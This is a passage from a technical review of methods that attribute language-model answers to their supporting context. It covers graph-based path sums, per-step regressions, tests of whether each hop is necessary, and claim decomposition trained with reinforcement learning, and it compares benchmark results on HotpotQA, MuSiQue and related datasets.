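This measure assumes that all the evidence should matter about equally, so an accurate attribution would score low if the answer relied mostly on one sentence. Coverage would also still be 1 if S1, S2 and S3 each received 1/6 of the credit and irrelevant text received the other half. Because coverage is calculated only from the final shares, it doesn't show whether the credit passed through the correct reasoning steps. Checking that would require labels for the sources behind each step.

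### Results on three tasks

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, using the same five base methods for both. They built two of the tasks, Math and Facts, from existing datasets and took the third, MorehopQA, from earlier work:

- Math consists of 1,258 arithmetic word problems, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. The model reasons freely, and the attribution explains its last sentence. Every original sentence of the problem counts as evidence.
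- Facts gives the model nine claims from Wikipedia and an instruction to list three of them. The attribution explains two of the three.
- MorehopQA asks for a further operation on a multi-hop answer. One question is how many letters lie between the first and last letters of a film director's first name, where the text identifies the director through an actress and her role.

The table gives the coverage on Math for direct attribution, followed by the coverage for CAGE.

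| Base method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deletion | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |
| Sentence replacement (ReAGent) | 0.252 → 0.437 | 0.309 → 0.472 | 0.196 → 0.458 | 0.250 → 0.436 |
| Context Length Probing | 0.411 → 0.483 | 0.441 → 0.502 | 0.368 → 0.456 | 0.423 → 0.446 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |
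| Attention × gradients | 0.518 → 0.621 | 0.148 → 0.153 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.406 → 0.399 |

CAGE raised coverage in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and the average gain was 40%. Most of this came from sentence deletion and sentence replacement, where the gain averaged 87%, compared with about 9% for the other three methods. Context Length Probing also perturbs sentences, but it measures how much the whole distribution of possible next tokens shifts. The gradient methods gained clearly on Llama 3B but hardly at all on either 8-billion-parameter model.

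The base method can matter more than CAGE's graph. On Qwen 8B, integrated gradients without CAGE had a coverage of 0.582, higher than sentence deletion with CAGE. On Llama 8B, the same method reached only about 0.16, and adding CAGE didn't fix this. Even the best result, 0.635, leaves more than a third of the evidence outside the expected range. The inserted sentences were also easy to dismiss, since "Unrelated sentence." contains nothing that a model could confuse with the problem.

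CAGE did better in all 120 deletion-test comparisons across the three tasks. It reduced the area under the curve by an average of 11% on MorehopQA and Facts and 16% on Math. For sentence deletion with Qwen 8B on MorehopQA, RISE fell from 0.305 to 0.230. Some improvements were tiny, such as 0.185 to 0.184, and the comparisons share examples and models, so they are far from 120 independent results. But gradient methods improved on these tests even where their coverage stayed flat, which suggests the gain isn't an artefact of the equal-shares assumption.

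In one MorehopQA example, three sentences of the prompt contained the evidence. Direct attribution credited only one of them, while CAGE credited all three and the question. In a Facts example, CAGE credited a claim that appeared earlier in the list but wasn't one of the two being explained. Walker and Ewetz think the model was tracking the claims it had already used to avoid repeating them. However, the researchers had chosen the listed claims themselves, so the model may not have chosen claims to avoid repetition.

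### Does influence flow in fixed shares?

CAGE divides a step's credit in fixed proportions among the sources it draws on, regardless of which part of the step the answer uses. Suppose the model instead writes "The bridge opened in 1931, and its designer was born in Lorn", with weights of 0.4 on S4 and 0.3 each on S1 and S2. The answer puts a weight of 0.8 on this step but uses only the birthplace. CAGE still gives S4 the highest score, 0.32, compared with 0.24 each for S1 and S2 and 0.2 for S3, even though S4's opening date is irrelevant to the answer. Splitting the step into its two clauses would help, because each clause would then have its own row of weights.

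Fixed shares also can't show whether an answer needs several sources together or whether any one of them would be enough. CAGE and the linear ablation methods both have this limit.

Row normalisation also causes a problem when a step comes from the model's memory. If the model writes "Berlin is the capital of Germany" without needing the supplied documents, two of them might have raw influences of only 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing by the total turns these into 0.75 and 0.25, and CAGE then gives the two documents full credit for the step. Because the scores always add up to 1, they cannot show that an answer had no source in the prompt.

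Despite this, normalising helped in the tests. Walker and Ewetz tried CAGE without it on 100 MorehopQA questions, with these RISE scores for sentence deletion (lower is better):

| Version | Qwen 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 0.241 | 0.179 |
| CAGE | 0.186 | 0.139 |
| CAGE without normalisation | 0.212 | 0.183 |
| CAGE without normalisation, negative scores allowed | 0.214 | 0.180 |

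On the larger model, summing over paths helped only when the rows were normalised. Without normalisation, the weights can grow as CAGE multiplies them along a path, and in one example a sentence that nobody had asked about came to outweigh the rest. Walker and Ewetz write that relaxing either constraint consistently made results worse, but that holds only for sentence deletion. With attention × gradients, the versions differed by at most 0.008 in RISE, and on the 8-billion-parameter model CAGE did very slightly better without normalisation.

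### What happens to sources that oppose the answer?

A source can make an answer less likely. If the context also included a sentence about a second designer from the southern coast, deleting it might raise the probability of "the northern coast". CAGE would set this negative influence to zero. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative weights make the path sums unstable, since signs flip along a path and positive and negative contributions cancel out. For example, a source that makes a step less likely would count as support for the answer if that step makes the answer less likely.

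The last two rows of the table show that allowing negative scores made almost no difference. But neither version used normalisation to limit the totals, so Walker and Ewetz did not test signed weights in a normalised graph. They leave signed graphs to future work.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, get signed scores without multiplying weights from sentence to sentence. Their method, also called DeltaTrace, runs the model twice on the same response $y$, once with the original context $C$ and once with the context tokens masked. It then divides the difference in log-probability,

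$$\Delta F=\log p(y\mid C)-\log p(y\mid C_{\text{masked}}),$$

among the context tokens by working backwards through the model's operations. Ordinary gradients use the slope at a single point, which misjudges large changes. If the input of $x^2$ goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8, but the slope of 6 at $x=3$ predicts a rise of 12. The straight line between the two points has a slope of 4, which gives exactly 8. DeltaTrace uses the slope between its two runs for each operation, so the tokens' scores add up to $\Delta F$.

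The response $y$ can include the reasoning as well as the answer. S2 then gets credit for making "Varga was born in Lorn" more likely, without anyone having to trace the answer back to that step. But a source also gets credit for a digression that the answer doesn't use.

Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace mainly with FlashTrace, a method by Pan, Liu and colleagues. FlashTrace attributes the answer first, then attributes the reasoning tokens that received credit, and repeats this for a few rounds. On 95 MoreHopQA questions with Qwen3-8B, the area under the deletion curve was 0.070 for DeltaTrace and 0.128 for FlashTrace. The test suits DeltaTrace because it masks tokens the way DeltaTrace does and scores the same full response that DeltaTrace attributes.

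Evidence recovery is a more independent check. On 48 HotpotQA questions, Liang and colleagues counted how often a method ranked every marked fact within the top 30% of the text. DeltaTrace did so for 85.4% of the questions and FlashTrace for 75.0%, but the older AttnLRP reached 87.5%, one question more than DeltaTrace. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace reached 95.8% and FlashTrace 58.3%. On a synthetic task that follows a variable through ten assignments, DeltaTrace with Qwen3-8B found 90.5% of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace 83.4%. The sentence recovery scores used only positive contributions, and DeltaTrace differs from FlashTrace in many other ways, so the results don't show how much the negative scores helped.

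### AttriCoT: an equation for every step

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also score every step against everything before it, but they don't sum over paths. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the input and the response into units, such as sentences. For each response unit $y_t$, it fits the equation

$$\frac{\log p(y_t)}{|y_t|}\approx\gamma_t+\sum_s\alpha_{st}X_s+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau t}Y_\tau,$$

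where $|y_t|$ is the number of tokens in the unit, and $X_s$ and $Y_\tau$ are 1 if an input or response unit is present and 0 if AttriCoT has removed it. The coefficients $\alpha$ measure the influence of the input, and $\beta$ that of earlier steps.

By default, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time. Each run gives the log-probability of every later unit, so the number of runs grows with the number of units rather than the number of pairs. With single removals, each coefficient essentially equals the drop in a later unit's log-probability when the earlier unit is removed, so the method amounts to leave-one-out applied to every step.

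In the Alder Bridge example, AttriCoT would link the reasoning step to S1 and S2, and the answer to that step and S3. A reader would have to combine these links to trace the answer back to S1 and S2. Multiplying the coefficients wouldn't work as it does in CAGE, because they are changes in log-probability, not shares. CAGE with sentence deletion starts from much the same measurements but converts them to shares before multiplying them.

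Wei and colleagues tested the scores by removing up to 20% of the units before each step, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring how far the step's log-probability fell. They used four reasoning models and five sets of questions covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's area under the curve was 3% to 19% larger than that of the better version of Thought Anchors, which masks sentences and measures the shift in the whole next-token distribution. On the logic puzzles the two methods were nearly level, and Thought Anchors scored slightly higher for one model. The test favors AttriCoT because AttriCoT fits the same quantity that the test measures.

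A version that needed less computation, which set attention weights to zero in one layer, scored at most about half as high as AttriCoT. Doubling the number of runs by also removing pairs of units usually improved the results by less than 1%. This small gain doesn't rule out strong interactions between steps, because the equation is linear and can't represent them.

The coefficients also show that input units mattered a lot for the first few steps, then less as the model built on its own text. Direct attribution would lose the most there. Input units became more important again somewhere past the middle of the response, and later for harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the problem to check its answer, but they have not yet confirmed this. None of their question sets includes documents to answer from, so AttriCoT's accuracy at tracing steps to passages is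 untested.

### VTRACE: adding up all the paths in an image question

*Tracing the Evidence* applies path sums to models that answer questions about images. Its method, VTRACE, scores each pair of tokens by how closely the information that one passes on through attention matches the change it produces in the other, and keeps only positive scores. It divides all the scores by the largest one to get a matrix $W$, then combines the paths with a formula that the statistician Leo Katz devised in 1953 to measure status in social networks:

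$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I.$$

This is the same sum as in CAGE, since $A(I-A)^{-1}$ equals $(I-A)^{-1}-I$, but the weights differ. CAGE makes each row add up to 1, while VTRACE scales the whole matrix at once and uses $\gamma$ to set the weight of longer paths.

The value of $\gamma$ changes the relative scores. In the Alder Bridge example, the largest weight is 0.8, so VTRACE's scaling changes the weight of the link from the step to the answer to 1, the weights of the links from S1 and S2 to the step to 0.625, and the weight of the link from S3 to the answer to 0.25. With $\gamma=0.8$, the scores of S1, S2 and S3 are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as in CAGE. With $\gamma=0.4$, all three scores are 0.1. Halving $\gamma$ halves the score of S3, which links directly to the answer, but quarters the scores of S1 and S2, which reach it through two links.

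In one example, the evidence was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through words in the model's reasoning such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to 2nd. A method that follows only the strongest paths would miss the many weak ones that carried the cap's influence.

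An ablation supports this on a larger scale. Across six sets of visual questions, leaving out the indirect paths raised the deletion area from 0.327 to 0.362 when VTRACE ranked image patches alone, and from 0.187 to 0.273 when it ranked patches and words together. The tests used only vision-language models and prompts that were short next to a stack of retrieved documents, so the gain may differ for text.

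Another approach, FlowTracer from *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), prunes the paths by filtering attention into a graph that leads towards the answer. It also balances the flow into and out of each token. It needs the answer to be in a known place, so it is hard to use on open-ended text. The paper warns that graphs from very long contexts may be noisier, and it does not treat attention as a full explanation of reasoning.

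### Do models need the hops that annotators marked?

Coverage and recall treat the marked evidence as what the model should have used. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested whether the model needed this evidence by removing the evidence for one hop at a time and asking the question again. Their *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR) is the share of removals after which the model no longer answers correctly. It is calculated for each question the model got right with nothing removed, then averaged across those questions. If the model still gives the northern-coast answer when either S1 or S2 is removed, but not when S3 is removed, that question scores 1/3.

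The table gives averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. The control removes a similar length of other text.

| Questions | BNR | Accuracy, full context | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, one hop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5% | 63.8% | 59.9% | 36.3% |
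| Plausible Distractors | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

On HotpotQA, the answer stayed correct after about five out of six removals. The share was only a little lower on MuSiQue, although its designers had filtered out questions with shortcuts that 2021 models could exploit. The last two sets add false reasoning chains to mislead models that take shortcuts, but the answer still stayed correct after about half of the removals or more.

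These figures weaken HotpotQA as a test of faithful attribution, since a method can lose recall for leaving out a fact that the model didn't need. But Tao and colleagues point out that BNR, like other removal tests, doesn't show what the model did internally. A model may read a fact from the context when it is there and rely on memory when it isn't.

The removal test also measures something different from CAGE, which keeps the written response fixed and explains how it came about. Tao and colleagues let the model answer again, so it can write different steps and still reach the same conclusion. S1 could therefore have shaped the step about Varga in one response without being necessary for the answer.

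Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to make every hop necessary. They gave the entities invented names, rewrote the evidence and added complete chains that lead to wrong answers. In one example, Evan Hale's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are on display at different museums. A model that skips the family relationship can't tell which museum is the answer. BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly. Removing other text left about nine in ten of the correct answers unchanged, so the failures came from losing the evidence.

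A smaller experiment with 73 questions separated the effects of these changes. New names and rewritten evidence raised BNR from 23% to 58%, and adding the competing chains raised it to 91%. The first increase fits the idea that models had been answering from memory, since they can't have learned about invented people. But rewriting also spread some facts over several sentences, which may account for part of the increase. None of the papers on CAGE, VTRACE or DeltaTrace used these rebuilt questions, which would be a better test of whether path sums find the evidence a model needed.

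### Using a document without being able to name the link

Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and discarded any that the tested models could answer from an incomplete set of documents, which left 1,312 that required every document. They then translated these into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that a model might have to combine an English document with a French one.

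One two-hop question from HotpotQA asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says that she was chief of protocol. The researchers also asked about each hop of such questions separately. When the question and documents were all in English, Gemma 3 27B failed the first sub-question in about 10% of the cases where it got the full question right. For Chinese questions with at least one document in another language, it failed only the first sub-question in 33% of such cases. Some of these failures may have been answers in the wrong language, a common error for Chinese and Arabic questions.

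A model that can't name Shirley Temple when asked can evidently still depend on the first document, which supplies that link. Meng and colleagues tested this by erasing tokens and measuring the fall in the probability of the correct answer. When the model had failed the first sub-question, the first document still received at least a third of the credit that the two documents shared. In most settings, its share was higher than when the model had answered both sub-questions. Adding other documents on the same topic as the first one also hurt accuracy more than adding unrelated documents did.

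Conversely, in up to 18% of the cases where the model got the full question wrong, it had answered both sub-questions correctly. Asking it to think step by step helped only a little in these cases. Supplying the sub-questions in order and feeding each answer into the next prompt raised the average F1 on these cases from 7.2% to 39.8%.

Both results limit path sums, because CAGE can pass credit only through steps the model writes down. If the model links the two documents in its hidden states and writes only the answer, the graph has no intermediate sentence, and CAGE gives the same result as direct attribution. Deleting the first document still works in that case, because no written step can replace it.

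## Does splitting an answer into separate claims recover its evidence?

Splitting an answer into claims and citing a source for each usually makes the citations better match the evidence that annotators marked. It helps most with multi-hop answers, but only if the model doing the splitting can also read the context. Training on labelled evidence also helps, and experiments so far haven't separated the two effects.

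### The facts an answer leaves out

An answer that draws on several facts often doesn't state all of them, so Balasubramaniam and colleagues treat finding its evidence as a reasoning task rather than a search task. When an answer comes without written steps, they have a model write them afterwards.

Their example is the HotpotQA question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The answer, "Yes, both were American", contains neither name, so a search for similar text could match almost any sentence about an American. Their model first identifies the information about each man in the documents. It then generates two claims, "Scott Derrickson is an American director" and "Ed Wood is an American filmmaker", and cites one sentence for each.

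The northern-coast answer would become "Ines Varga designed the Alder Bridge", "Varga was born in Lorn" and "Lorn lies on the northern coast", which lead to S1, S2 and S3. To write these claims, the model has to do more than split the answer. It must first find Varga and Lorn in the context, which is already most of the task of attribution.

### Splitting without reading the context

In an earlier method, from *Enhancing Post-Hoc Attributions in Long Document Comprehension via Coarse Grained Answer Decomposition* (Ramu, Goswami and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 split each answer into claims using only the question and answer. A separate search method or language model then looked for the evidence. The paper defines claims as containing only information already in the answer. This suits long answers that state several facts, but it can't recover Varga or Lorn.

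One example answer states that an oil-based primer creates a smooth surface on cast iron and helps the paint adhere. Given the whole sentence, GPT-4 found the two correct source sentences but added an irrelevant one about applying paint. It returned only the two correct sentences when the answer was split into one claim about coating the iron and another about what the primer does.

They compared this approach with leaving sentences whole and with the much finer splitting used by FActScore, a fact-checking method. The table gives F1 scores, computed from only the top result for the two search methods, MonoT5 and BM25.

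| Method that finds the evidence | Dataset | Whole sentences | Question-aware claims | Very fine claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Verifiability | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | QASPER | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 70B | Verifiability | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | QASPER | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| MonoT5 | Verifiability | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MonoT5 | QASPER | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
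| BM25 | Verifiability | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| BM25 | QASPER | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Question-aware claims clearly helped the language models on QASPER, where GPT-4's recall rose from 0.15 to 0.32, but made little difference to the search methods. Very fine claims did worse than whole sentences in every case except with the language models on QASPER. FActScore split one chatty answer into claims such as "The person is looking for information" and "This is a question", which no document could usefully support.

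Fact-checking research shows a similar trade-off. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to split text into claims that a separate verifier could judge accurately. The model averaged 8.1 claims and led to a verification F1 of 71.8%. FActScore averaged 22.9 claims and reached 65.5%, while a method that averaged only 1.7 reached 65.9%. The number of claims isn't the only factor, since another method averaged 8.3 and reached 69.8%.

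Splitting can also lose the relation between two facts. Suppose an answer states that the Alder Bridge opened late because the river flooded. The context might support each fact without supporting the claim that the flood caused the delay. Magomere and colleagues' model therefore identifies relations such as cause and time before it writes the claims.

### Does the split help when the model can see the documents?

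Balasubramaniam and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the documents, the question and the answer. In one prompt, they asked it to write claims and cite a sentence for each, and in the other, they asked for the citations directly. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Dataset | Claims first | Citations directly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.802 | 0.696 | +0.106 |
| HotpotQA | 0.751 | 0.608 | +0.143 |
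| Verifiability | 0.402 | 0.272 | +0.130 |
| QASPER | 0.478 | 0.491 | −0.013 |

Both prompts included an instruction to reason step by step, and the researchers attribute the whole difference to the split. But the prompt for splitting the answer also included an example of a hidden link. For the question of who wrote the 1925 novel narrated by Nick Carraway, the claims should name *The Great Gatsby*, even though the question and answer don't. The direct prompt had no such example, which may explain part of the gain on multi-hop questions.

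The loss on QASPER is small enough to be chance, but there are reasons to expect little benefit from splitting on this dataset. Ramu and colleagues note that QASPER answers are short, about 15 words on average, and often copied from the paper, so there is little to split. They also count 3.65 evidence sentences per answer. A prompt that allows one citation per claim will miss some of those sentences if the answer yields only one or two claims.

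### Most multi-hop errors are omissions

Balasubramaniam and colleagues then tested more models with the claims-first prompt.

| Model | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | HotpotQA precision | HotpotQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.979 | 0.236 | 0.713 | 0.413 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.941 | 0.699 | 0.724 | 0.781 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.964 | 0.351 | 0.869 | 0.413 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.963 | 0.428 | 0.809 | 0.481 |

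On MuSiQue, nearly every sentence that these models cited was correct, but three of the four found fewer than half of the marked sentences. A reader who checked GPT-4o's citations would usually lack the evidence to verify the answer. Asking a model to write claims first evidently doesn't ensure that it writes all of them. Omissions make up a smaller share of the errors on QASPER and Verifiability, where the four models' precision was only 0.34 to 0.61.

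Two details of the test may exaggerate the omissions on MuSiQue. The researchers discarded any citation that didn't appear word for word in the context, so a model that found the right sentence but misquoted it lost recall without losing precision. MuSiQue also marks evidence by paragraph, and the researchers had a language model choose the sentences, so the recall figures measure agreement with that model's choices.

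A separate experiment showed the same pattern on HotpotQA, which doesn't have the second problem. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 70B to list the sentences that support an answer. Its recall was 95.6% on SQuAD, where one sentence is usually enough, but only 37.5% on HotpotQA, although its precision there was still 87.6%.

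Newer models can cite two facts reliably when the text is short. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models for an answer and every line it was based on. They hid two facts among unrelated one-sentence facts totalling 10,000 characters. Each frontier model they tested got both the answer and the lines right at least 98% of the time. In a separate test with two relevant sentences in book text of up to a million characters, models still cited incomplete evidence.

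Multi-hop questions were also the hardest kind in *ResearchQA* (2026), which tested eight systems on scientific papers. Citation accuracy on those questions ranged from 0.444 to 0.821, while no system scored below 0.703 on simple lookups.

### DecompTune: training a model to write the claims

Balasubramaniam and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to write claims and cite evidence in a single response. They call the method DecompTune. The training data came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue, QASPER, Verifiability and LongCite, a set of automatically generated questions about long documents. They prepared about 90,000 examples in three steps:

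1. Lengthen the documents. Some MuSiQue and HotpotQA documents have only a few sentences, so a language model expanded them to at least 500 words. It had to keep the original sentences word for word and avoid repeating their information elsewhere.
2. Write the claims. An untrained Qwen2.5 14B split each answer into claims and wrote out its reasoning.
3. Link the claims to evidence. The same model assigned each claim to one of the sentences already marked as evidence. It saw no other sentences, so it could link a claim to the wrong piece of evidence but couldn't choose an irrelevant sentence.

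The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to reproduce the reasoning, claims and citations. The second was reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The model writes eight responses to the same example, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Three rewards counted equally:

- The format reward is for responses that a program can separate into reasoning, claims and citations.
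- The validity reward is the share of citations that appear word for word in the context.
- The accuracy reward compares the citations with the marked evidence.

If $A$ is the set of cited sentences and $E$ is the set of marked ones, the accuracy reward is

$$R_{\text{accuracy}}=\frac{|A\cap E|}{(1-\alpha)|A|+\alpha|E|}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, this is the ordinary F1. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.75, which gives more weight to recall. For the northern-coast answer, citing only S3 would score 0.5 under F1 but 0.4 under the weighted version, while citing all four sentences would score 0.86 and 0.92. The weighted version therefore penalizes missing evidence more and excess citations less. In training, the validity and accuracy rewards also gave partial credit for citations that were close, but not identical, to a correct sentence.

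### Results and ablations

The table compares F1 scores on the four test sets that have marked evidence. The untrained Qwen models split the answer first, then looked for each claim's evidence in a separate call, because they followed the single-call prompt poorly.

| Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | QASPER | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state matching | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.330 | 0.370 |
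| AttnAttrib, one attention head | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.542 | 0.529 | 0.302 | 0.257 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 0.537 | 0.595 | 0.382 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.802 | 0.751 | 0.478 | 0.402 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.514 | 0.560 | 0.449 | 0.483 |
| DecompTune 7B | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.462 | 0.492 |
| DecompTune 14B | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.455 | 0.520 |

DecompTune 7B beat hidden-state matching and AttnAttrib by about 40 points on the multi-hop datasets and about 12 points on the other two. It was close to or ahead of GPT-4.1 mini on all four.

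The comparison with the two internal methods mixes several effects. Hidden-state matching and AttnAttrib received only the original answer, so for the two directors they had to trace "both were American". Giving both methods the separate claims would show how much of their deficit comes from the missing names, but the researchers didn't try this. They also didn't compare against keyword or embedding search. The closest evidence is from Radevski and colleagues, who found that embedding search had an F1 of only 0.191 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.782 for a small model they trained.

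Most of DecompTune's improvement came from reinforcement learning. These are the 7B model's averages over the four datasets:

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.637 | 0.301 | 0.404 |
| With reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.707 | 0.554 | 0.618 |
| With reinforcement learning, $\alpha=0.75$ | 0.669 | 0.621 | 0.642 |

Fine-tuning alone only matched the untrained 7B model's F1 of 0.407, but it used one call instead of several. Training claims written by a stronger model improved the results of fine-tuning, but this advantage disappeared after reinforcement learning. The share of word-for-word citations stayed near 100% during training with the validity reward but dropped quickly without it.

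The researchers write that weighting recall more heavily maintained precision, but the table shows that it fell by 4 points. On QASPER, precision fell from 0.564 to 0.455 while recall rose from 0.351 to 0.468. A reader would get more of the evidence but would also have more irrelevant sentences to check.

### Did the models learn to reason or to match the labels?

All four datasets used for testing in those tables also supplied training data. The researchers kept the test questions out of training, but a model could still learn patterns specific to each dataset, such as how many sentences usually count as evidence.

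Radevski and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to list supporting sentences directly, without writing claims. Its recall on HotpotQA was 20.0% when it was trained only on SQuAD, and its precision on SQuAD was 41.3% when it was trained only on HotpotQA. The SQuAD-trained model had apparently learned to cite too few sentences for two-hop questions, and the HotpotQA-trained model too many for simple ones.

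Balasubramaniam and colleagues tested DecompTune on summaries of US government reports (GovReport) and abstracts of scientific papers, two kinds of summary that were not in the training data. These have no marked evidence, so GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 1 how well the citations together supported each part of the text.

| Method | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | Government reports | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
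| Hidden-state matching | 0.341 | 0.531 | 0.620 | 0.524 |
| AttnAttrib | 0.330 | 0.546 | 0.628 | 0.531 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.455 | 0.588 | 0.780 | 0.687 |
| DecompTune 7B | 0.583 | 0.839 | 0.716 | 0.583 |
| DecompTune 14B | 0.569 | 0.837 | 0.730 | 0.651 |

DecompTune still beat the two internal methods on the summaries, but by much less than on the multi-hop questions, and this time Claude Sonnet 4 beat it. This could mean that part of what DecompTune learned is specific to its training datasets, or that summaries benefit less from splitting because they state most of their facts explicitly.

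It is also unclear whether a trained model needs to write claims at all. Radevski and colleagues' small model, trained on HotpotQA's human labels, reached an F1 of 0.835 on that dataset, about the same as DecompTune's 0.825. The scores aren't directly comparable, because Balasubramaniam and colleagues had lengthened the documents, but they show that a model can recover most two-hop evidence without writing out the steps. The published ablations don't include a direct test, which would train the same Qwen model with the same rewards but no claims.

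### Making the evidence first and the question second

Human labels for evidence are expensive, so Radevski and colleagues generated their own training data. Their method, SynQA, picks a chain of sentences from linked Wikipedia articles, then has Llama 70B write a question and answer that require all of them. The supporting sentences are therefore known in advance. This avoids asking a language model which sentences support an existing answer, a task at which models miss a lot of evidence. SynQA also adds similar articles as distractors, and the full dataset has about a million examples.

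The table compares the 1-billion-parameter model, after training on different data, with Llama 70B without that training. QuAC is a set of questions from conversations, and the researchers reworded the questions to stand alone. None of the models was trained on QuAC.

| Model and training data | HotpotQA precision | HotpotQA recall | HotpotQA F1 | QuAC F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, untrained | 87.6% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 88.7% |
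| Llama 1B, untrained | 5.3% | 28.1% | 8.9% | 15.4% |
| Llama 1B, evidence chosen by language models | 50.6% | 58.6% | 54.3% | 75.9% |
| Llama 1B, SynQA | 89.6% | 69.4% | 78.2% | 91.1% |
| Llama 1B, human labels from HotpotQA | 87.5% | 79.9% | 83.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama 1B, SynQA with SQuAD and HotpotQA labels | 89.3% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 93.6% |

SynQA did much better than labels chosen by language models, and it transferred to QuAC far better than HotpotQA's human labels did. But its recall on HotpotQA was 10 points below that of the human labels. This may be because Llama 70B sometimes writes a question that needs only part of the chain. Such questions would teach the small model to cite unnecessary sentences and would make it less clear what counts as evidence.

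Synthetic data can also teach a model to format citations without teaching it to cite supporting evidence. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) describes a model that habitually appended citations to its answers but stopped entirely when given retrieved documents. That model had learned to answer without documents, so the result may not apply to SynQA, but it is a reason to score the cited sentences as well as the citation format.

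Radevski and colleagues also tested whether better attributions help people judge if an answer is correct. Twelve participants judged answers with and without the cited sentences highlighted in the text. They took 149 seconds per answer and were right 86.4% of the time with SynQA's highlights, compared with 172 seconds and 84.1% with no highlights. With highlights from the untrained 1B model, they took 163 seconds and were right 77.3% of the time. The group was small, but the last result suggests that poor attributions can make people less accurate than having none.

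### A reconstruction can differ from what happened

DecompTune and SynQA both find text that supports an answer, rather than text that influenced it. Their training rewards citations that match marked evidence, regardless of how a model reached the answer. Many of the answers came from people or commercial search engines, so the model that writes the claims often had no part in producing the answer.

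If a model answers the northern-coast question from S3 alone, DecompTune should still cite all three sentences, which would hide the shortcut from a developer. Balasubramaniam and colleagues didn't test whether deleting the cited sentences changed the answers, so the separate claims show one way to derive the answer from the context, but the original model may have derived it differently.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) makes the same distinction for the reasoning that models write before they answer. It calls a step *process-faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and *context-faithful* if the context supports everything the step states or the step follows logically from the context. GRACE measures only context faithfulness, which is a form of support.

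### GRACE: checking each step against the context

Citing the right sentences doesn't guarantee sound reasoning from them. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 28.6% of HotpotQA questions were marked wrong even though the system had read all the necessary evidence. The test required an exact match, so some of these answers may have been correct but worded differently.

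GRACE locates such errors step by step. Pham and colleagues collected reasoning from ten models on MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and two sets of logic exam questions. They had a language model describe what was wrong with individual steps, grouped more than 30,000 descriptions by similarity, and merged the groups into eight types of error. The first four types in the table occur mainly in multi-hop questions, and the others in logic questions.

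| Error | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | Concluding that a director died in Rome because the film was Italian and the text mentions an embassy there |
| Contradiction | Naming the Russians as the winners at Borodino when the text states that the French won |
| Confusion | Giving the Dutch name for a type of college as the Finnish one |
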